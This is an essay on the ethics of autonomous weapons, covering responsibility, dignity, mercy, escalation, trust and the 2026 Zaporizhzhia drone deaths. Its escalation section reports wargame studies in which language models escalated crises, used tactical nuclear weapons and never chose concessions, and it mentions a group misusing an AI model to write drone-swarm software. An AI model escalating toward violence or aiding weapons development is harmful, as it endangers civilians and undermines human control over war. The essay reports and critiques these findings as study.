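### Would robots signal that the sender may leave?

Villagers who inform on insurgents are in danger if the army they helped goes home. Thomas Simpson argues that they would have good reason to expect an army made up mostly of robots to leave. Because of the moral saving, a government risks little by sending robots and gives up little by withdrawing them, whereas it finds it harder to withdraw once its soldiers have died. Gartzke thinks an enemy would reason in much the same way, since a state that sends machines may have gone to war only because it risked little by doing so.

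One critic replied in 2019 that the signal depends on context. If fewer soldiers die, voters put less pressure on the government to bring its forces home, so sending robots could equally signal that the government plans to stay. If robots do part of the job better than soldiers, civilians might see a refusal to send them as a lack of concern. And people who can't tell a robot from a heavily armoured soldier would receive no special signal.

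Somalia supports the critic, because the United States had put soldiers at risk there and the deaths of some led it to leave. But Simpson is right that soldiers are a more convincing signal of commitment than robots at the start. A government that cares little about a country might send robots there but would hesitate to send its own troops, so troops help civilians tell a committed government from an uncommitted one. With robots, a government's promise to stay is less believable but easier to keep. Which matters more to a particular village is an empirical question, and Simpson and the critic both rely on guesses about how civilians would see it.

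A government could show commitment in other ways, for example by stationing some soldiers and officials among the population while robots do the most dangerous work, but that would give up part of the saving.

### Losing the practice of judging

The philosopher Shannon Vallor fears that soldiers could lose moral judgement the way factory workers lost their skills. When machines took over the skilled part of a trade, workers stopped practising it and the skill died out, which sociologists call deskilling. On Vallor's view, which owes a lot to Aristotle, people learn to judge well by repeatedly making real choices and living with the results. If machines make most decisions about whom to attack, fewer soldiers will get that practice, and in time few will remain who can teach good judgement.

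Vallor's argument can rest on the risk to civilians, even without the claim that judging targets is good for soldiers. Even with excellent autonomous weapons, people have to write the target profiles, decide where to send the weapons and notice when something has gone wrong. Officers who have never judged a target themselves may do this badly, and civilians would suffer as a result.

Sigurd Hovd, who writes on military ethics, thinks Vallor concentrates too much on the individual. An officer's good judgement depends partly on the institution, which provides a role, rules, colleagues and procedures. Hovd therefore expects technology to do most of its damage by changing what the institution can do. For example, a targeting staff may include a lawyer who can question a strike and a junior analyst who can ask for another look at the video. If software replaces the staff, the commander may be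 as conscientious as ever, but nobody has the job of raising doubts.

The soldiers in the Army's Iraq survey had plenty of practice making real choices, yet some mistreated civilians and many were unsure how to act. This fits Hovd's view slightly better than Vallor's. Soldiers can learn cruelty from war as well as judgement, so those with less experience of it are not always worse judges.

Hovd's account also suggests that an army could preserve its officers' judgement by keeping the lawyer and the analyst and having officers regularly assess simulated targets, much as airline pilots practise emergencies they rarely meet. Vallor allows that technology might improve moral skills as well as erode them. But training takes time and people, and an army that automated to save both will be tempted to cut it. The loss of judgement could also go unnoticed until the officers who learned to judge without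 machines had retired.

### Weapons that react to one another

Two automated forces could start a battle that neither government wanted. Suppose both sides guard a border with armed drones that answer any attack with one and a half times as many missiles, and one drone fires a single missile by mistake. If each answer takes five seconds, the twelfth comes after a minute and consists of about 130 missiles. An officer would probably still be trying to find out what had happened.

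If each response were only 80% as strong as the last, the exchange would die out. The danger therefore depends on the rules for responding as well as on speed. A gun that only shoots down incoming missiles doesn't add to the exchange, but a weapon that strikes back at the launcher does. Engineers could build in delays and limits, but each side has a reason to loosen them because it fears falling behind its rival.

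Recent experiments don't test this kind of speed. Most put large language models in the place of national leaders and let them take turns. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which each of five models played out crises among eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All the models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, even when the starting situation was neutral. The escalation was often sudden and followed no predictable pattern.

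In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play 21 nuclear crises against one another. Each turn, both players chose at the same time, each announcing an action and then taking either that action or a different one. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it went at least as far as each step ("tactical" nuclear weapons are those meant for the battlefield).

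| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

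Payne also built in accidents, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more drastic one and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from these accidents, although it had already chosen a large nuclear campaign in one case and a final nuclear warning in the other. An accident is much more dangerous when both sides are already close to all-out war.

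Models are more restrained when they answer single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 escalation scenarios, each in several versions, and asked each version five times. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. They often changed their advice when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

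Payne's rates are higher than these partly because a long game gives a model more chances to use a weapon. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them in about 28% of 16-turn games, still far below the 64% to 86% that Payne found. Facing a rival who also escalates may explain some of the remaining gap, but the models, scenarios and options also differed, and Payne's players were trying to win.

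Neither experiment included people, but Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues that did. In that study, models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. These results are a good reason not to let a language model direct a country's response to a crisis. They are weaker evidence about a drone that follows fixed rules, because it is not given the goal of winning a war and cannot act outside those rules.

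Unmanned weapons might also calm a crisis. A government that loses a drone has no dead crew to avenge, and war games comparing drones with crewed aircraft offer some evidence that this limits escalation. But this restraint depends on leaders having time to decide that a lost drone is not worth a war, and a system that strikes back automatically would remove that time.

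## Which objections would remain if the machines worked well?

Most of the problems described so far would shrink if autonomous weapons made few mistakes and governments used them with restraint, but some critics would still object. One group argues that such weapons create a "responsibility gap", in which no one can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful death. Others think it is wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill, even if it always chooses a lawful target.

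### Sparrow's argument that nobody is responsible

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated AI. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. This is not a targeting error. The machine knows what the soldiers are doing and has a reason to kill them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a pilot did this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom they should charge here, and argues by elimination:

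1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it, above all the deaths of civilians.
2. The programmers can't answer for this attack unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices they could neither predict nor control, and nobody blames parents for what their grown children do.
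3. The commander can't answer for it either. If the weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence what it does but don't determine it.
4. The machine can't answer for it, because responsibility makes sense only where punishment does, and nobody can punish a thing that doesn't suffer.
5. So nobody can answer for it, and using such a weapon is wrong.

Sparrow regards his opening premise, that someone must be responsible for deaths in war, as the least we owe an enemy. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone being answerable treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible.

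If engineers built a machine whose suffering moved people to pity, courts could punish it. But the machine would then no longer be expendable, a problem that also arises in Simpson's dilemma about trust.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes enough decisions that the commander is not in control, but does not understand them well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects sophisticated weapons to stay in this middle position for the foreseeable future.

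### Who could answer for the deaths?

In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus questions whether a killing is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for it. On one view, what matters is whether the target has made himself liable to attack, for example by threatening others unjustly. Suppose a sleepwalker shoots a man who is about to murder a family. Nobody can hold the sleepwalker responsible, but the would-be murderer has no grounds for complaint. This is a good answer for lawful targets, but it doesn't help with civilians or surrendering soldiers, the people Sparrow is most worried about.

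Another reply relies on command responsibility, the legal doctrine that commanders answer for crimes by their troops if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits machines badly because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. Prosecutors could instead charge the commander directly for launching the weapon. But Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that international criminal law requires intent. A commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if the weapon loses contact and then kills in a way nobody could have foreseen. States could narrow this gap in criminal law by making it a crime to release such a weapon recklessly. Even when nobody can be prosecuted, someone may still be morally to blame.

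Leveringhaus thinks Sparrow excuses commanders too easily. Commanders know that the weapon may do something unexpected and choose to expose people to that risk, so they are responsible for the choice whether it is reasonable or reckless. Similarly, someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground doesn't control which child it bites, but is still responsible for the bite.

Sparrow considers a version of this reply in which the commander is like a gunner, who accepts that some shells will miss. He finds this an odd way to treat a "smart" weapon, because it treats the weapon's choice of target as if it were a stray shell. He also thinks it unfair to punish officers for decisions they did not control. But his own comparison with child soldiers suggests otherwise. If a warlord sends a ten-year-old with a rifle into a village, most people blame the warlord for the killings, and they blame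 him more because they can't blame the child.

A hard case remains when the commander tested the weapon thoroughly and took every reasonable precaution, but it bombed the surrendering soldiers anyway. The commander was neither murderous nor reckless, so nobody is to blame. Nobody is to blame either when a well-maintained missile loses its steering and hits a school, and people call that an accident. Sparrow would say that the bombing, unlike the missile strike, was the machine's decision. Whether it was depends on how much of a mind the machine has, so his argument is weak against a weapon like the Harpy and stronger against machines that nobody has built yet.

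Responsibility could also be shared among the engineers, testers, officers and ministers who put the weapon into use, or rest with the state. Leveringhaus gives the example of Robert Bales, an American sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and shot civilians. The United States compensated those affected, although Bales had acted outside the chain of command. A state can pay compensation without finding an individual culprit. But a family can receive money without learning who decided and why, and when many people share responsibility, each can blame the others. An army could name one officer in advance who will answer for the weapon, though that officer may be blamed for errors that no supervisor could have caught.

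When a soldier kills unlawfully, there is in principle someone to blame, which has some value, but often nobody is punished. Many soldiers in the Army's Iraq survey would not commit to reporting a comrade who harmed an innocent noncombatant. If machines killed far fewer people unlawfully, it would be strange to reject them mainly because nobody could be blamed for the remaining deaths.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

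On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) identifies them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Ukrainian officials and experts say that operators directed the drone to the station and that software trained to recognise propane tanks was meant to pick the final target. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby without reaching the tanks. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report, adds that it crashed into a wall and that the debris killed the three.

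These accounts all draw on a *New York Times* investigation, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises its evidence. The drone was one of about six flying together. They carried cameras but transmitted no radio signals and had no antennas through which an operator could have steered them. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage, and say one held unencrypted pictures of the terrain and code showing what kinds of target the drone could recognise.

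The evidence comes from the Ukrainian side. Officials showed the reporters two other drones with the same computer, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians, and it is somewhat unclear which drone the code came from. As with the V2U, the missing antennas are better evidence that nobody was steering the drone than that it could choose a target. The claim that it could choose a target depends more on what Ukrainian experts say they found in the code.

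If they are right, the drone was an autonomous weapon, but it had little left to choose. Sparrow doubts that it was fully autonomous. In the Jacobin interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he points out that people had decided to attack gas tanks and had picked the station. He compares the drone to the Harpy and says that weapons have had this ability for a long time. To him, the main new developments were that civilians had died and that the Russians had used a chip almost anyone can buy.

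The reports don't identify the unit that launched the drone or the people who wrote its software. Nvidia confirmed that photographs of the recovered hardware showed its Jetson Orin, a civilian computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia denied selling it in Russia and said it could not track what resellers do. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes a Russian group that used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to write software for a swarm of attack drones, but this appears to be a separate case.

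Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Perhaps nobody did, and a pilot steering by hand might have hit the same wall. But blame doesn't require intending to kill those particular people. If the station was a civilian object, aiming at it was unlawful, however the drone steered. If it was a military target, perhaps because it fuelled army vehicles, the attackers still had to consider what an explosion there would do to people nearby. In both cases somebody chose to send an experimental weapon to a petrol station in a city, and can be held responsible for that choice.

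The victims' families do not know who was responsible for the attack. Russia is unlikely to tell them, and a drone without a radio link leaves little record of what it did. This makes an investigation harder, but Sparrow describes a different problem, in which nobody is to blame even though everyone knows who did what.

Sparrow had already qualified his argument in *Robots and Respect* (2016), where he wrote that it had been controversial and probably relied on a more demanding idea of autonomy than most debates about weapons do. Some weapons then in development seemed to him to have no agency, so they might simply carry out their commanders' intentions. He also accepted that machines might one day distinguish targets more reliably than people in limited settings, such as attacks on warships or tanks. He still wanted a ban, but gave a different reason for it.

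### Two strikes with the same result

Suppose two enemy soldiers are loading mortars in separate trenches. A drone operator watches the first man on camera, decides to kill him and fires a missile. An autonomous weapon, released an hour earlier to attack mortar crews in the area, finds the second man and fires the same kind of missile. Both men are lawful targets, both die instantly, and nobody else is harmed.

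Anyone who thinks a killing by a machine is worse than one by a human with the same results must object on other grounds. Critics have pointed to respect, dignity, the killer's reasons and the possibility of mercy.

### Does a machine fail to respect the people it kills?

Sparrow's 2016 argument starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever we do to a person intentionally, even in war, must be "aimed at him as a subject". It runs:

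1. An attacker must treat an enemy as a person, not merely as an obstacle.
2. This requires a relationship between the killer and the person killed, in which the killer recognises the facts that make that person a legitimate target.
3. When a weapon chooses the target, no human being stands in that relationship to the target.
4. So the killing is disrespectful, however accurate the weapon is.

But familiar weapons don't obviously allow more respect for the people they kill. An officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates has no idea who is there, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If the missile officer can respect the people at those coordinates, a commander who releases an autonomous weapon can respect the mortar crew it attacks. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are only tools, but adds that the comparison might make people less comfortable with missiles and mines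 rather than more comfortable with robots. That is plausible for landmines, though much of the opposition to them arises because they kill civilians for years afterwards. Few people want to ban artillery on the grounds that the gunner doesn't know the victim.

Sparrow therefore appeals to convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no pain, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. What counts as mutilation depends partly on what a society regards as degrading. He argues that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill expresses deep disrespect for human life, and he cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to the idea. If respect depends partly on such shared understandings, using such a robot is disrespectful.

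Leveringhaus distrusts arguments that rest on revulsion. People can find harmless things disgusting and feel nothing about serious wrongs. Sparrow's version partly avoids this objection, because a convention can make an act insulting, as it does with a rude gesture. But his comparison with corpses has a weakness, since an army can stop mutilating the dead without anyone dying as a result. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, keeping the convention would lead to more civilian deaths, and a society would have good reason to change it.

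Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer", though he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty. He was still opposed in 2026, and told Jacobin that machines would make more and more decisions about targets unless people banded together to stop this. But he found it hard to worry much about an anti-tank mine that can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle.

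### Does death by machine violate dignity?

The argument from dignity concerns the victim's standing more than the killer's attitude. Its proponents hold that every person has a worth that forbids others to treat them as a mere thing. They argue that a machine only matches sensor readings to a profile and cannot understand what a life is worth, so someone killed because of such a match dies as a thing, even if a conscientious soldier would have attacked the same person.

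*The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the ICRC's blog, argues that when an autonomous weapon attacks people, lives end without any "realization of the weight of the decision", and the person who authorised the attack never has to confront the killing. It treats this as a moral line and says that talk of acceptable risk can obscure what people are deciding.

Leveringhaus tests the idea against Kant's rule that we must never treat people merely as means. A pilot who bombs civilians to frighten their government into surrendering breaks the rule, and a programmer who sends an autonomous weapon to kill them for the same purpose breaks it no more seriously. The argument is harder to make for enemy soldiers, because the ethics of war already permits killing them and gives them much less protection against being used as instruments. Critics have to show that a machine adds some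 further indignity, given that a gunner 20 kilometres away also kills without looking anyone in the eye, using a shell that cannot understand the value of a life.

Civilians at risk might well prefer a careful machine to frightened soldiers. Sparrow discusses a claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. He replies that such consent is coerced, because people are offered only the machines or something worse when they did nothing to bring about either.

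He is right that this preference can't justify the war or make an attack on the village acceptable, but it may still matter to an army that will attack anyway. A hostage who prefers a calm captor to a nervous one has not agreed to the kidnapping, but anyone who could choose the captor should choose the calm one. It would be odd to put villagers in greater danger for the sake of their dignity when they would rather be safe.

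### Can a machine kill for the right reasons?

Strawser, whose principle of unnecessary risk favours sending drones instead of pilots, has also argued against autonomous weapons, with the philosophers Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins. Their 2015 article includes an argument that would apply even to a machine whose choices matched those of an excellent soldier:

1. It matters morally that people who kill in war do so for the right reasons, not only that they kill the right people.
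2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons.
3. So there is something morally deficient about a machine's decision to kill, even when a good soldier would have made the same one.

One objection is that even a machine that worked well would not act for moral reasons. Its supporters ask us to imagine a sociopath who joins the army and obeys every rule but doesn't care about the people he kills or spares. Many of us would be uneasy about sending him to war. If that's because he lacks moral reasons, a machine should make us uneasy too.

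But the unease may arise because people find it hard to believe that a sociopath will never break the rules, even when told to assume it. Shells are a problem for this argument as well. Nobody minds that a shell has no reasons, because the gunner has them. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could answer that a gunner's reasons apply to the target, whereas the commander who released the autonomous weapon had no reason to kill this mortar crew in particular. That difference is real but small, since the commander had a reason to kill any mortar crew in the area, including this one.

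The three philosophers claim only that soldiers are preferable when other things are equal. Other things are equal in the case of the two trenches, and the argument may well succeed there. But suppose the soldier's missile also kills a boy whom the machine would have detected and avoided. Few people would say that the soldier's better reasons made up for the boy's death.

### Can a machine show mercy?

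During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because of the trousers, although the laws of war would have allowed it.

A soldier who may lawfully kill someone is also free not to, and may hold back out of pity. Leveringhaus thinks this freedom to reconsider at the moment of attack is valuable. People who send an autonomous weapon give it up, because they decide to kill before anyone has seen the target, and the weapon will not change that decision out of pity. In his view, something valuable is lost even if all of the weapon's attacks are lawful.

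The difference between the two strikes is more tangible in this argument than in the others. Both men died, but only the first had a chance of being spared by someone who saw him. The soldier might have let him live if he had been struggling with his trousers.

A shell in flight can't show mercy either, and its gunner often can't see the target, so the argument also counts against artillery. The argument's supporters may be willing to accept that. A more serious objection is that a soldier who is free to spare people the law allows him to kill is also free to kill people the law protects, as Sergeant Bales did. Nobody knows which happens more often, so an army that replaced soldiers with machines that obeyed the law might lose some acts of mercy but prevent more murders.

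Engineers could also build in some leniency, by programming a weapon to hold its fire whenever a lawful target looked helpless or to spare one target in 20 at random. This would save some of the lives that mercy saves, although nobody would call it mercy. Critics who still felt that something was missing would have to say that the motive matters apart from the lives saved, which is the argument about right reasons again.

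By 2022, Leveringhaus had concluded that neither his own argument nor the arguments from responsibility and dignity show that autonomous weapons are morally repugnant. He is more troubled that they may kill bystanders by accident, because nobody can fully predict what the weapons will do.

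## Can a weapon be trusted, or only relied on?

If nobody can fully predict what an autonomous weapon will do, the people who fight beside it or live near it need a reason to tolerate the uncertainty. Armed forces usually call this reason trust. Philosophers distinguish normative trust, which is depending on an agent to take one's interests into account, from reliance, which is merely acting on the expectation that something will behave predictably.

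In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen explains the difference between trust and reliance with an example from the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust. A teacher notices that a colleague walks past the office at five to twelve every day, and starts using this as a signal to leave for class. If the colleague doesn't appear one day, the teacher may be late but has no grounds for complaint. If the colleague had promised to knock and forgot, the teacher could fairly feel betrayed. Baier thought that people can rely on objects but can trust only other people.

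The same difference between trust and reliance exists in war. Suppose a patrol crosses a road at two o'clock every night, when the enemy's sentries change shifts. The patrol relies on the sentries, but they betray nobody if they change shifts early. A comrade who agreed to cover the crossing and went to sleep instead has betrayed the patrol. An autonomous gun covering the road seems more like the sentries. The patrol can learn how the gun behaves, but the gun has made no agreement, and if it fails to fire, it has malfunctioned, not betrayed anyone.

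Nguyen thinks people can also trust objects, in a different sense. A climber who trusts a rope has stopped asking whether it will hold, and feels something sharper than disappointment if it doesn't. Soldiers may come to trust a familiar weapon in this way, but that does not show that the weapon deserves their trust. Soldiers who stop asking are also more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

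### Who trusts whom to do what?

Philosophers often analyse trust as a three-part relation in which P trusts Q to do X. Asking whether "we" can trust an autonomous weapon leaves P and X vague, and the answer depends on both.

| Who trusts (P) | What they need to happen (X) | What they can go on |
|---|---|---|
| **Soldier beside the weapon** | It fires when needed and never at friendly troops | Training and experience with it |
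| **Commander** | It keeps to the targets, area and time in its orders | Test results and reports from the field |
| **Civilian in its path** | It recognises a civilian and holds its fire | Rumours, and what it did to the neighbours |
| **Ally** | Its owner uses it in ways the ally can defend | Whatever the owner chooses to share |
| **Public at home** | Its owner uses it lawfully | Official statements and news reports |

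A soldier may spend months with the weapon, while a civilian may encounter it only once. Allies and the public are trusting a government much more than the weapon itself.

The same weapon can deserve one person's trust and not another's. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, imagines a highly lethal drone that a regular army unit finds trustworthy because it reliably kills the enemy. Peacekeepers might find the same drone deeply untrustworthy because it is unlikely to help their mission.

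Wood also draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that the words people use about trust fall into two broad groups. One is about performance (whether someone is capable and reliable) and the other is about morals (whether they are sincere and ethical). The two can conflict in a weapon. One that calls off strikes when civilians are nearby is safer for them but less reliable at destroying vehicles, which may annoy the unit that needs the vehicles destroyed.

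### Knowing what a weapon will do, and why

Soldiers have a particular problem with autonomous weapons, according to Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*. Armies teach soldiers to trust their equipment and to trust one another, but an autonomous weapon fits neither pattern. Roff and Danks, in *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, call the two patterns "thin" and "thick" trust. Their argument runs as follows:

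1. Thin trust means knowing *what* something will do. It rests on past behaviour, so it works only in familiar conditions.
2. Thick trust means knowing *why* someone acts. A soldier who understands a comrade's values, beliefs and dispositions can expect sensible behaviour even in a situation neither has met before.
3. Conditions in battle change fast, and training can't cover them all. Soldiers therefore need thick trust in one another, but only thin trust in a rifle, which has no reasons for what it does.
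4. A weapon that adapts and makes its own plans may do something new even in familiar conditions, so thin trust in it is hard to achieve.
5. The weapon has no human beliefs or desires, and the way armies now buy weapons and train with them gives soldiers little chance to learn what it has instead. Thick trust is therefore out of reach too.

Paradoxically, more autonomy leads to less trust, at least for weapons of the near future. Danks gives an example in the Increment interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?* If he tells a robot to clear a room of hostile forces, he doesn't know how it will move through the room or whom it will classify as hostile. To trust it in a surprising situation, he would need to know what it prioritizes.

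This argument is convincing for a robot sent to clear a room but weak against a weapon like the Harpy, which only looks for radar signals on a list. Roff and Danks limit the argument to machines that respond to changes in context and plan beyond their immediate goal.

Thick trust also falls short of normative trust. A detective may understand a burglar's motives well enough to predict every break-in, but wouldn't leave the burglar a key. On this account, soldiers mainly need a better basis for prediction. That could make the problem easier to solve, since engineers might give a weapon clear and stable priorities without giving it a conscience. In the Increment interview, Danks says a difficulty remains, because engineers are good at building systems that work well in particular contexts but not at building ones that notice when the context has changed.

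Roff and Danks suggest three remedies, and think armies may need all of them. A specialist soldier could act as the weapon's handler, as with military dogs. The whole unit could train with the weapon, either starting in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. And armies could change how they develop and buy weapons, so that everyone involved understands what they are getting.

### Could soldiers handle a weapon like a dog?

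Wood has done the most to develop the idea of a handler. Nobody can see into a dog's mind, yet handlers trust dogs in combat because long familiarity has taught them when a dog is likely to misbehave. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Wood concludes that trust depends more on familiarity than on seeing how a system works.

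A weapon's handler would therefore start working with it while engineers were still training its software, learn what data they used and try to trick it into making mistakes. In the field, the handler would decide whether conditions were safe enough to release it, and could refuse an officer's order to release it. The handler would also take part in repairs and retraining, and would answer for what the weapon did, as a dog's handler answers for taking off the muzzle.

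The comparison has limits, several of which Wood acknowledges. Networked software can repeat one mistake across many weapons, unlike a dog, which makes its mistakes alone. Handlers also have to watch for different signs, because software fails from programming errors or data that an enemy has tampered with, rather than from fear or frenzy. Handlers can also grow too fond of a machine that is meant to be expendable. One American bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot.

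A software update can also change a weapon overnight and make its handler's instincts out of date, whereas a dog changes little from week to week. Wood accepts that even a handler cannot be sure how a system will behave in a new environment, the situation that led Roff and Danks to ask for more than thin trust. Handlers would probably make these weapons safer, mostly by knowing when not to use them.

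### Simpson's conditions for trust

People in the weapon's path never get to train with it. They are the people Thomas Simpson is concerned with when he argues that an army can't defeat insurgents without civilians' trust. He means normative trust that is also rational, which usually requires good evidence. On his account, a villager who rationally trusts a soldier to protect her:

- believes that the soldier is competent to do it;
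- believes that the soldier is free to choose whether to do it;
- has evidence that the soldier will take her into account, most commonly because the soldier has good character;
- cares about the result, and would feel betrayed if the soldier let her down.

A robot could be competent, but Simpson thinks it fails the other tests because it has no motives. Its rules will sometimes lead it to do things we would call terrible judgement in a person, but the robot isn't someone the villager can feel betrayed by. A robot with good character could pass, but using one would lose the moral saving.

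The critic who replied to Simpson in 2019 thinks this standard is too high for soldiers as well. A villager sees what soldiers do, but not why. Because officers punish misconduct, a soldier may behave well only to stay out of trouble. Foreign soldiers may also have very different values from hers and put the mission above her safety. Even excellent character might not help her, since a conscientious soldier could hesitate to shoot insurgents whom she wants dead.

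Simpson has argued elsewhere that people can judge character indirectly, through the institutions someone belongs to. The critic answers that this does not solve the problem, because the villager then needs evidence about the institution.

According to the critic, trust more often rests on a relationship with limited expectations. A car owner trusts a mechanic who is competent and has good reason to honour a commitment to a customer, without needing to know whether the mechanic is a good person in general. The owner would still feel betrayed by careless work. Such trust doesn't need a moral purpose, since one bank robber can trust another to help with the robbery.

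This is a good reply to Simpson's claim about character. Villagers can reasonably trust soldiers because of their discipline, their orders and what happens to those who disobey. It is less successful as a defence of trusting robots, because the mechanic has taken on a job and knows that the owner is counting on it, whereas a robot has taken on nothing. The critic accepts that trusting today's robots may be little more than reliance, but thinks this could change if people come to have something like relationships with them.

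People do respond to machines socially on very little evidence. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot that mostly turned their own phrases back to them, believed it understood them, and its creator's secretary confided in it. This shows how easily people trust machines, but it doesn't show that the machines deserve that trust. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) rightly asks separately whether people can trust robots, whether robots can be trustworthy and whether people should trust them. The critic also admits that villagers who have seen no accidents might rationally trust a weapon that is in fact very dangerous.

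### Trusting the people behind the machine

Perhaps people who say they trust a machine mean that they trust its makers and owners. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg takes roughly this view of designed objects. When a phone fails, he argues, the user feels betrayed by the company. Nguyen objects that a climber wonders whether a particular rope is still sound after years of use, not whether its manufacturer had good intentions. The maker's honesty is therefore not enough, but weapons units can inspect their own equipment. So others also have to trust the people who maintain a weapon and decide when to retire it.

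Some writers would drop the idea of trusting AI altogether. In *Trust in AI*, Balis and O'Neill (2022) cite the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's view that nobody needs to trust an AI, because engineers can build it so that people answer for its failures. Balis and O'Neill keep the word, but define it as having certain expectations of the AI's behaviour without assuming that it has motives, which philosophers call reliance. They consider trust in the surrounding organisation the most difficult part, and arguably the most critical. Their paper for RUSI, which builds on earlier work by the defence company QinetiQ, aims to help armed forces adopt AI, but the point about organisations doesn't depend on that aim.

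To show that it can be trusted, an organisation might have to meet the standards that Bryson and Chris Schmitz propose for public bodies that use AI: clear and just lines of human accountability, and staff who can verify that the systems work correctly. The British Ministry of Defence has similar rules, summarised in *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card for its project teams. They require qualified staff, designs that operators can understand, and assessment for as long as a system is in use.

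Such rules give soldiers and commanders some evidence to judge by, but a villager can't inspect any of this. She needs evidence she can see, such as published instructions for behaving safely near the weapon and an officer who answers complaints. She may learn most from how the army behaves after the weapon wrongly kills someone, because admitting fault is damaging and an army that only wanted to look trustworthy would be tempted to avoid it.

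Even a very open army would be asking people to accept some risk. McFarland observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that trust allows for uncertainty about what an AI system will do, while legal discussions focus on how people can reliably control it. An army that talks only about trust may therefore fail to explain how it will maintain that control.

### How armed forces talk about trust

*Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) examines how American, British and Australian defence documents use the word "trust", and argues that the word helps military robots and AI gain acceptance. An American advisory board called trust "core" to the Defense Department's success in adopting autonomy more widely. The Australian Army's strategy includes a chart that begins with a few robotic additions to existing vehicles and ends with "Trusted Autonomy" replacing them, as if trust would come automatically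 with the technology. Several documents also contrast trustworthy democracies with adversaries who supposedly care less. The paper objects that the focus on making weapons trustworthy pushes aside the political questions of whom they will be used against, and for what purpose.

The paper concentrates on documents that use the language of trust. It gives good evidence of how they are worded but doesn't show how the wording affects decisions or readers.

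The US Air Force has a unit called the Human Trust and Interaction Branch, according to Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots*. Armies do have a legitimate reason to study trust, because soldiers can trust a machine too little as well as too much. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes experiments in which people preferred human forecasters even after seeing an algorithm do better. A crew that switches off a good anti-missile gun for similar reasons could lose its ship. Some American documents therefore ask for "appropriate" trust, matched to what a system can do. The criticism is fair when an army tries to raise trust without improving the weapon or telling people more about it.

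### A robot at a checkpoint

Suppose an army puts a robot in charge of a checkpoint outside a town. The robot stops each car, scans it and raises the barrier, and it is allowed to fire on cars that don't stop. A woman drives through on 40 mornings without trouble, so she has some reason to rely on it. One night her son is bleeding badly, and she drives towards the barrier at high speed with her lights flashing.

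In Roff and Danks's terms, her 40 mornings gave her thin trust, which is little help in predicting what the robot will do tonight. For thick trust, she would need to know what the robot prioritizes when a car comes too fast, and nobody has told her. She might not know the soldiers at an ordinary checkpoint either, but she knows why a person might lower a rifle at the sight of an injured child. A handler of the kind Wood proposes might know that the robot misjudges fast cars at night and turn off its gun at dusk, which would protect her even if she had never heard of the handler.

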